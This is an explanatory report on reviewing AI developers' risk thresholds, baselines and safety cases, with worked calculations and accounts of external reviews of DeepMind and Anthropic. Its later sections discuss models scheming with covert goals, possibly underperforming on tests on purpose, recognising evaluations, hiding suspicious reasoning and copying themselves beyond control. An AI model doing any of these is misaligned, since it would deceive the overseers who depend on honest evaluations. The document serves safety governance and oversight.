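*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they do not consistently specify whether they use a "pre-AI" or a "post-AI" baseline. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction between fixed historical standards and assessments of the risk that a new model adds.

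Resetting the baseline after each release hides how much the total risk has grown. If a developer accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from its previous one, ten releases can raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each release passes. If the baseline were fixed before the first release and each model added the full 5%, the second release would fail because the total increase would be just over 10%. The problem is worse if companies use each other's models as baselines, because the increases then compound over more releases. Fifty releases that each added 5% would multiply the risk by more than 11.

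A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because changes that other people caused are attributed to the new model. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, withholding the new one may prevent little harm. A reviewer should therefore ask for comparisons with both the current baseline and the fixed one. The first helps the reviewer decide whether stopping this release would reduce the danger, and the second shows how far the total risk has risen. The developer should also state a fixed level of total risk at which it would accept no further increase, however small.

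### The argument that a competitor already creates the risk

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had frameworks that considered the risks of their models relative to competitors' models. The argument is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company's stricter safeguards no longer protect the world much. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to the export controls of June 2026.

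The argument has some force. Safeguards take money and time that a company might use better elsewhere, and a company that is alone in keeping them may lose customers to a less careful rival. Biologists sometimes reason the same way, though under strict official oversight, because one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus adds less risk than one working on a new virus.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI use the argument only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a model and judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

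These conditions are hard to meet. A company struggles to measure its own model's capabilities, and knows less about a competitor's. It may not even be able to see all of the competitor's safeguards. Williams and colleagues also identify several ways in which the total risk could rise even if the two models were equally capable:

- Attackers may not know that the rival's model can help them.
- They may find the rival's model difficult to use, for example because they would have to run it on their own computers.
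- They may be able to combine the two models to do more damage than either allows.
- Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models.
- If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

The argument can also excuse every company at once. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an illustrative example in which three companies are each 80% likely to build an AI system able to kill everyone. The first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe enough. If the companies' chances of building one are independent, the probability of disaster is about 89%. With one company gone it would still be about 86%, so each company could say that it added only three percentage points, and a large danger could seem to be nobody's responsibility.

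A reviewer who receives this argument should ask for tests of both models, separately and together, and for evidence about who would use each one. The reviewer should also ask whether the rival's model will stay available. If it runs on the rival's own servers, the rival can fix or withdraw it, which would leave the developer that relaxed its safeguards with the most dangerous model on the market. The argument is stronger if people have already downloaded the rival's model, because nobody can recall it. Even then, the argument justifies at most a change to the affected safeguards and does not make the total risk acceptable.

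Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice allows companies to compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how to protect a model against theft. They find it less clear whether the Code allows this for other safeguards.

### What experts and recent proposals recommend

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most invitations went to a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The network's members come from government, business, universities and civil society.

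The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, with a justification for each and an allowance for uncertainty. They also thought companies should publicly disclose any breach. They did not agree on what should happen after a breach, how many levels of threshold there should be, or how to justify a particular one. The survey's possible grounds for a risk threshold included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, other industries' limits and people's preferences. A reviewer can therefore cite the survey when demanding a justification, but will find little in it to help choose between justifications.

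In their survey, Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied they were. Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent. Even so, Koessler and colleagues favour regulators as the decision-makers, while the surveyed experts preferred to involve several groups.

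Opinions also differ on whether thresholds should be quantitative. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, much as Stelling and colleagues recommend for every company. Ziosi and colleagues accept that numbers are easier to compare and add up, but warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is. The survey asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but Schuett and colleagues do not list this among the qualities that experts generally agreed on.

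Koessler and colleagues take a middle position: they would set risk thresholds now but not rely on them alone. This is the most practical approach for a reviewer, because even a rough number lets the reviewer notice that fifty small risks add up to a large one. However, the reviewer should be suspicious of a narrow pass and should not approve a system based on the number alone.

### When words are enough

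Denmark's experience with hazardous plants shows the value and limits of objectives without numbers. Most Danish risk analyses after 1995 used qualitative methods, often diagrams of the barriers between a hazard and an accident. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found these diagrams useful for judging safety measures, but the methods did not provide a consistent standard for protecting people nearby. Officials had to decide case by case how far a plant should be from its neighbours, and did not always consider how to treat very rare accidents.

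The agency recommended keeping qualitative methods if each word for frequency corresponded to a numerical range. A reviewer of an AI system could accept the same compromise. "The system poses no unacceptable risk" is too vague, because it leaves the reviewer to decide what is unacceptable. "A mass-casualty attack that would not have happened without the model is extremely unlikely, meaning less than one in a million a year" is much better, because another reviewer can dispute it and a regulator can add it to similar estimates for other systems.

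Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code accepts qualitative estimates, such as a "moderate" risk or an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. European reviewers therefore cannot reject an estimate merely because it has no number, but they can still ask what "unlikely" means.

For some risks, even a probability range would be a guess. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of loss of control, for which there is no relevant historical data. A reviewer may then accept an objective with no probability if the developer names the outcome to prevent, explains why no credible range exists and sets a testable condition. Aviation, for example, has a rule that no single failure should cause loss of life. An AI developer could similarly require that no single failed safeguard should let a model copy itself outside the company's computers. The reviewer could then ask the developer to switch off each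 safeguard in turn, in a sealed test environment, and see whether the others still stop the model.

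## How should a reviewer judge the thresholds that stand in for the objective, and changes to them?

Developers usually decide whether to release a model by comparing its test results with a capability threshold. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether a model below the threshold would also stay within the risk limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer can derive the threshold from the risk limit. The developer first sets the limit, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and uses the risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In 2024 they observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was.

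### A worked example

Suppose that groups attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year and that 0.1% of attempts succeed (all figures in this example are hypothetical). With a new model's help, 0.3% would succeed. The added risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate:

20 × (0.3% − 0.1%) = 0.04 extra successful attacks a year

That is one extra attack every 25 years. If the developer has promised to add no more than 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century, the success rate can rise by at most 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.05 percentage points. The threshold is then a success rate of 0.15%, and the model is well over it.

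The developer could add safeguards. Whether they are enough depends on how well they work and on figures that nobody knows precisely.

| Attempts a year | Success rate without safeguards | Share of the increase that safeguards remove | Extra successful attacks a year | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | None | 0.04 | No |
| 20 | 0.3% | 90% | 0.004 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.3% | 70% | 0.012 | No |
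| 20 | 1% | 90% | 0.018 | No |
| 50 | 0.3% | 90% | 0.01 | Only just |
| 100 | 0.3% | 90% | 0.02 | No |

The model may also change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates yearly harm from the effort needed to get around safeguards, but assumes a fixed number of attempts. If the model in the example led to ten more attempts a year, the addition would be 0.016 (30 × 0.12% − 20 × 0.1%), which is over the limit even with the 90% safeguards.

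A developer cannot test for a 0.15% success rate directly, because that would mean staging thousands of attacks, so it has to divide the attack into steps. Suppose a group must complete five steps, with success rates of 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying these rates gives the original 0.1%. The limit allows the model to multiply overall success by 1.5, so a model that helps only with the third step can raise success in that step from 10% to 15% without exceeding the limit. The developer could measure this by giving volunteers a harmless version of the step, with and without the model.

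Thresholds for single steps can miss a combined effect. A model that raised the chance of success at each of the five steps by a tenth would raise overall success by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) and exceed the limit, although no step came near its own threshold. Leaving out alternative routes causes a similar error. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the example of an attacker who can break into a network through phishing or a software flaw. If each route has an independent 20% chance of working, the attacker's overall chance is 36%.

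Very strict limits are hard to convert into thresholds. If there were 20 attempts a year, the objective of 10⁻⁷ a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would allow one extra success in every 200 million attempts, which is too small an effect for any trial to measure. A developer with such an objective would have to argue instead that its model gives no useful help with some essential step, or that attackers cannot get that help.

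The example suggests four checks.

| Check | Question | Evidence to request | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Why should this test predict the harm? | The risk model, and the reason for matching each test to a step | The test covers planning, but most attackers fail at a later step |
| Uncertain inputs | Would other plausible figures change the verdict? | Results for low and high values of each input | The model passes at 20 attempts a year and fails at 60 |
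| Margin | How much more capable could the model become after the test? | Gains from better tools, further training and more computing | Users spend ten times as much computing as the testers did |
| Detection | How likely is the test to miss a crossing? | The number of trials and the chance of a miss | The developer relies on ten failed attempts |

### Does the test measure what matters?

A test result predicts harm only if the test measures something that limits attackers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which navigating large codebases is the step where people without AI nearly always fail. A developer that knew this would test its model for that skill first.

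Tests often cover the steps that are easiest to test. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that most tests measure ideas and knowledge, which matter in the early stages. The later stages depend more on hands-on skill and have no agreed tests for AI. A model that doubles the chance of success in the planning stage doubles the chance of overall success if the other stages stay the same. This is true even if, as a developer could argue, the physical stages stop most attackers and keep the total risk low.

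Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published their reason for matching each test to a step in an attack. To estimate how AI changes ransomware attacks on small firms, they used scores on two sets of cybersecurity problems, BountyBench and Cybench. BountyBench suits the step of breaking in because some of its tasks involve attacking services exposed to the internet. For extorting a payment they used Cybench, on the grounds that it contains cryptography tasks and that strong encryption may affect ransom negotiations. They acknowledge that neither set is ideal for that step. A reviewer should ask a developer for the same kind of list because it makes weak matches easy to find.

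### How wide are the estimates?

Murray and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts so far to quantify a frontier AI risk. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage by states, using a method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

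They first estimated the losses from ransomware against small firms without AI. They put these at roughly $102 million a year, based on ten criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% success rate, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. They then estimated each quantity again, assuming the criminals had unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025, and ran 100,000 simulations that drew values from the estimated ranges. The most likely total was $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, nearly 200 times as much.

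Those estimates came from a language model that Murray and colleagues prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also assessed this one scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk was much larger in the humans' estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

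AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards on AI models and most of what defenders might do in response. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree. Several of them work at the campaign group SaferAI, but this advice goes against any interest they have in promoting the figures.

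Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to total losses from cybercrime. The calculation starts from estimated losses of $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the low or high end of that interval, with all other inputs unchanged, would move the result to about $14 billion or $136 billion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves and did not count the help that AI gives defenders.

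They compared the result with $1 billion, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and found that the added harm from public access exceeded it across the whole interval. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas 73% of their total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime that causes many small losses. Their conclusion about restricted access depends much more on the inputs. To stay below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and they don't claim that any existing controls do this. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to produce a figure.

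A reviewer can still use estimates like these by looking for conclusions that hold across the whole range. The finding about public access holds even if the baseline changes tenfold, so a developer that disagreed would have to dispute another part of the calculation. The finding about restricted access warrants less confidence.

Some developers may prefer broad bands to exact figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood. The likelihood is the chance that a model has the capability, multiplied by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The reviewer can check whether moving one input up a band would change the verdict.

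A developer may also decide to ignore its own risk model. Koessler and colleagues would allow a developer to keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if the capability brings large benefits or the developer has good reason to distrust the model's risk estimate. The reviewer should ask for that reason in writing. If the developer accepts every low estimate and rejects every high one, the model is not affecting any decisions.

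### Could the test miss a crossing?

In the worked example, the threshold for the third step was a rise in success from 10% to 15%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 680 people in each group to detect that rise. With 60 in each group, it would usually detect a rise to 30% but probably miss a rise to 15%.

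Real trials can be too small to settle the question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that human trials are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because reliable estimates of such rare events are lacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared an early version of the model Beam with a competing model, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given. The result was not statistically significant, the sample was small and one participant was an outlier. The developer still concluded that neither model materially helps novices, and used the trial as one input in assessing the risk of releasing Beam.

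That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small trial that finds no clear difference could easily have missed a large one. Unless some participants worked without either model, the trial also couldn't show how much the models helped, only whether one helped more than the other. A reviewer should treat such a result as almost no evidence either way.

Automated tests are easier to repeat. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for cyberattacks, based on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. A model would cross the threshold if it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of runs chosen in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none of 10.

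The number of runs matters a great deal, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. Testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but even a model with a rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about one time in nine. Their rule uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which is above zero after even one success, so one lucky run would be enough, although they say the rule avoids depending on one.

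A test can also be too easy to be useful. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because the best models already solve about 93% of it, which leaves little room to tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

Even with good results, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists how to make that decision among its open questions. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. A reviewer can test this by giving the results to two teams that do not confer. If the teams disagree, the developer needs to rewrite the threshold before relying on it.

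### How large should the margin be?

A model can become more dangerous after it is tested, even if the model doesn't change. On the simulated network, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a small budget could therefore place a model below a threshold that it would cross when well-funded attackers use it.

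The margin should at least cover the gains a developer expects before its next test. If the developer in the worked example expects better tools to increase the model's effect by half, it should allow only two-thirds of the permitted rise at the time of testing. The highest acceptable result would then be about 0.133% instead of 0.15%.

Expert forecasts may not be a safe basis for setting the margin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI to match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems only after 2030. Later tests found it had already done so. A developer that had set its margin by their forecast would have had no warning.

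Pistillo would add earlier warnings by having standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the components that make up a dangerous capability. A developer could then start preparing safeguards when the components appeared, which would help with those that take longest to build. The list would be of little use for a danger whose components nobody had identified.

### When did the developer fix the threshold?

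The Frontier Model Forum favours setting thresholds before development, partly because safeguards against weapons and advanced cyberattacks can take a long time to prepare. The reviewer should check when the developer chose the test, the number of runs and the pass mark, as well as when it set the threshold, because a developer that makes any of these choices after setting the threshold can still influence the verdict.

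Anthropic's policy of April 2026 named thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the tests that would show whether a model had crossed them. According to Anterola and colleagues, this in effect moved the decision to each model's system card. Anthropic has said that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks, which is a fair reason not to set them years in advance. It could still publish the tests for each model shortly before running them.

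The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, shows what can happen otherwise. One threshold concerned "significant" help for teams making new weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this described help that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because that reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

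Under the version in force since July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace a rare specialist on a well-funded team. This is more precise than the April version and probably more lenient, because a model would have to provide more help to cross it. But it is stricter about harm, since it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the April version referred to damage far beyond that. The wording alone doesn't show whether the threshold became stricter or more lenient overall, so a reviewer should ask Anthropic to apply both versions to Opus 4.7 and publish both results.

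Outsiders can also choose thresholds after seeing the results. Anterola and colleagues published theirs in July 2026, when they already knew that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would cross it and older models would not. They had no product to release, so the risk of bias is smaller, but the threshold has yet to be validated on models they had not seen.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Some revisions change what a developer will do after a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it now promises a delay only when it has a significant lead.

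Anthropic reasons that one company cannot control the danger alone. Anterola and colleagues quote it as calling safety "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers. On this view, a company that paused alone would lose its position to less careful rivals and might leave the world no safer.

That could be true, but it is a claim about competitors and does not imply that Anthropic's models had become less dangerous or its safeguards more effective. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the original promise, so a reviewer should ask what it had learned since then. If it had learned that governments and other companies had not followed its example, it could support that with evidence. It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic would do more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping, and the company has a large financial interest in the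 answer.

A reviewer should also ask about the timing of the change, because in the same month Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating research. This does not prove that the difficulty led to the change, but the company should be able to show when it began work on the new policy and who approved it.

In the same revision, Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category. Its earlier policy had said that AI could pose serious risks there but that the right threshold was not yet clear. Two months after the revision, Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 runs (6 of 10 in a more recent evaluation), and Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it. GPT-5.5 did worse on the same test, but OpenAI classed it as High and added the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic could still choose to add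 safeguards without a threshold, so this comparison covers only the companies' commitments, not the precautions they took. Still, when a revision removes a category just before it becomes relevant, a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the removal.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards, under strict conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The reason is that OpenAI's own safeguards then reduce overall risk by less, so the marginal risk of relaxing them is lower.

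Writing the exception in advance is better than inventing one under pressure, because a reviewer can judge it before anyone needs it. The reviewer should still treat the exception as part of the threshold. If a developer measures added risk from a competitor's model, the total risk it allows can rise whenever a competitor is careless. Suppose a competitor's model has already raised the success rate in the worked example from 0.1% to 0.3%, and OpenAI's would raise it to 0.32%. Measured from the competitor's model, the addition is 0.004 attacks a year, which is within the limit of 0.01. Measured from the original baseline, the total is 0.044, more than four times the limit.

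An exception should also end if the competitor withdraws its model or repairs its safeguards. The developer should say in advance how soon it would then restore its own safeguards, and who would check that it had.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

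This reason is closer to evidence about risk than Anthropic's was. The breach showed that a model could do serious damage before release and that OpenAI could misjudge which models needed monitoring. Both are good reasons to revise a framework, especially to apply its safeguards earlier.

But OpenAI made the announcement while it was still deciding whether another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It could have redefined Critical to exclude Astra, but on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level. The greater risk was to the safeguards, because OpenAI was also deciding what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release. A reviewer should compare the old and new frameworks' requirements one by one, and ask which of them would have prevented the July breach.

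### Telling a justified revision from a moved line

Thresholds should change as evidence improves. Murray and colleagues expect to update, retire and replace their risk models continually because crime changes. In one survey they cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A developer that never revised a threshold based on such figures would soon be enforcing the wrong threshold. Fixed thresholds could also discourage companies from making promises they might later regret.

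In the worked example, a developer can revise the threshold in response to new evidence without changing the risk it accepts. The threshold depends on the risk limit, the number of attempts and the original success rate, so the developer can recalculate it when it learns more about any of them.

| What changes | Highest success rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 20 attempts a year, limit of 0.01 extra successful attacks | 0.15% |
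| Better crime data show 40 attempts a year | 0.125% |
| Better crime data show 10 attempts a year | 0.2% |
| The developer raises the limit to 0.04 | 0.3% |

The second and third changes are justified if the data are sound. Raising the limit to 0.04 is different because no new fact about attackers or models supports it, and the new limit is exactly the success rate that the model reached. The developer might still have a case for accepting more risk, for example if the model turned out to bring much larger benefits. But it would have to make that case openly, as a change to the objective, and the reviewer should judge it by the standards for any new objective.

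A developer can also use new data as an excuse. If it looks for better crime figures only when a model fails, it will mostly find reasons to relax its thresholds. The reviewer should therefore look at the whole history of revisions. If every revision relaxed the thresholds and came shortly before a release, new evidence is unlikely to explain them all.

Reviewing thresholds on fixed dates would make this pattern easier to avoid, because a developer would have less freedom to time a change to suit a product. Pistillo reports criticism that safety frameworks lack a clear mechanism for updates. The developer should also publish the old and new wording with the evidence for the change, and require approval from someone whose pay and standing do not depend on the product's release.

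If a developer discovers during a release decision that a threshold is too lenient, it should tighten the threshold at once and apply it to the model in hand. If the threshold seems too strict, it is safer to apply the old one to this release and the new one from the next model onwards, though this could delay a harmless model by some months. A developer that thinks the delay would do real damage can ask for an exception, but an outside reviewer should see the results under both thresholds before the company grants itself one.

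## What can outside reviewers conclude, and what have their reviews found?

An outside reviewer can conclude that a developer followed its own objective, that the evidence shows its system meets the objective, or that the objective itself is good enough. News that a model "passed an independent review" could refer to any of the three.

### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer promises that its model will add less than 10⁻³ to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people (the figures in this example are invented). It runs every test in its safety framework, and the responsible executive approves the release before launch, so the developer has followed its own rules. Outside specialists then repeat the main tests and build their own risk model. Their best estimate of the added probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a credible range from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The whole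 range is below the limit, so the evidence shows that the model meets the objective.

The objective is still poor because it allows ten times the risk that Britain considers unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances, and the developer gives no reason for this. If 50 models each posed the maximum risk allowed and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 5% a year. A reviewer who checked only the procedures and the evidence could truthfully report finding no problems.

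A developer can break its own rules without exceeding a strict risk limit, for example by skipping a promised test when other evidence shows that the risk is very low. Reviewers therefore need to say whether they are checking that the developer followed its rules or that the risk is within the limit. These checks require different powers and skills.

| Conclusion | Mandate | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
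| The developer followed its own rules | To compare the company's conduct with its framework | Auditing | Dated records, test logs, approvals and staff |
| The evidence shows that the system meets the objective | To challenge the developer's argument and run new tests | Machine learning, safety engineering and the relevant field, such as virology | The model, its safeguards, raw results and unpublished evidence |
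| The objective is good enough | To question the objective, plus public authority to settle how much risk is acceptable | Risk analysis, law and ethics, with advice from the people at risk | The developer's risk model and its reasons for the objective |

Reviewers need less access to trade secrets to judge a developer's safety objective than to judge the evidence that the developer meets it, but they need more authority. Specialists can show that an objective leaves out a harm, or that its separate limits together allow more risk than the developer admits, but they have no mandate to accept a risk on the public's behalf. The audits that Illinois will require cover only whether developers follow their own rules.

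### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The company concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used internally, even if it had such goals. It argued that to cause such harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation. It used test results to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

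Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined that argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. They worked as follows:

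1. Each member read the safety case alone and listed doubts, so that nobody simply adopted a colleague's opinion.
2. The team tried to establish which decision the case supported, and which risks, system and users it covered.
3. They brainstormed ways the model could lead to severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
4. They checked each step of the argument and weighed the evidence for it.
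5. They wrote three counter-arguments, each explaining why the case might not justify deployment.

Many of the doubts concerned scope. The team could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The team also could not tell whether the system included tools and long-term memory. The company expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show it had stopped holding. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, because those abilities also make a product more useful.

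Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples to the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These cases show that ordinary checks can fail to prevent large losses even when no one is hiding anything, though because both were accidents, they do not show that a saboteur could do the same at will.

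The team also doubted that the tests could support such a broad conclusion. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. The company had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. The company also relied on human oversight without specifying how it worked, although people can overlook problems when they are tired, rushed or too trusting of automated systems.

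The most basic problem was that the safety case did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had declined to set an exact threshold because it thought society should decide which harms were severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state the scale of harm it means. To continue their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance.

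Whether their counterexamples count depends on that definition. CrowdStrike's update meets it, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the required amount. In its separate paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", so the company could argue that neither example counts.

A definition of harm also does not specify how likely that harm is allowed to be. Barrett and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for setting no numerical target for reducing risk and for not explaining why the remaining risks were acceptable. Because they did not propose a target of their own, they could say that the objective was incomplete, but not whether it was strict enough.

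The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision. They also praised Google DeepMind for publishing it and thought the gaps reflected the state of the field. Their verdict may be harsher than the document deserves, because they judged it as the basis for a deployment decision, a purpose it may never have had. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe. Some of the missing documents may exist unpublished. With closer contact, the reviewers could have returned the case at the start and asked for them, which might have saved much of the four months of work.

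### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had more access to the company it was reviewing, Anthropic. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low.

The review still changed what Anthropic reported. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not discouraged the model from writing down suspicious reasoning. Such training could make a model's written reasoning look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered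 the problem from the published version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR had two main objections. The model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. Anthropic also had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

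METR's next review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would be consistent with a chance of 1% or 49%.

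Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected to this statement in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. It also warned that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

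In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that allows for the expected corrections, METR gave separate verdicts on the steps of the argument:

- It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research.
- It was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low, because a model could greatly speed up AI development while people still chose the direction.
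- It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so in months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Its review is a good example of separating what is probably true from what the developer has shown.

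In all three reviews, METR rated how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It did not judge whether the accepted level of risk, "very low", was low enough, and neither organisation attached a number to the phrase. METR also agreed that the risk from automated research would stay very low if every developer had similar models and practices. That conclusion usefully covers the whole industry, but it uses the same undefined phrase.

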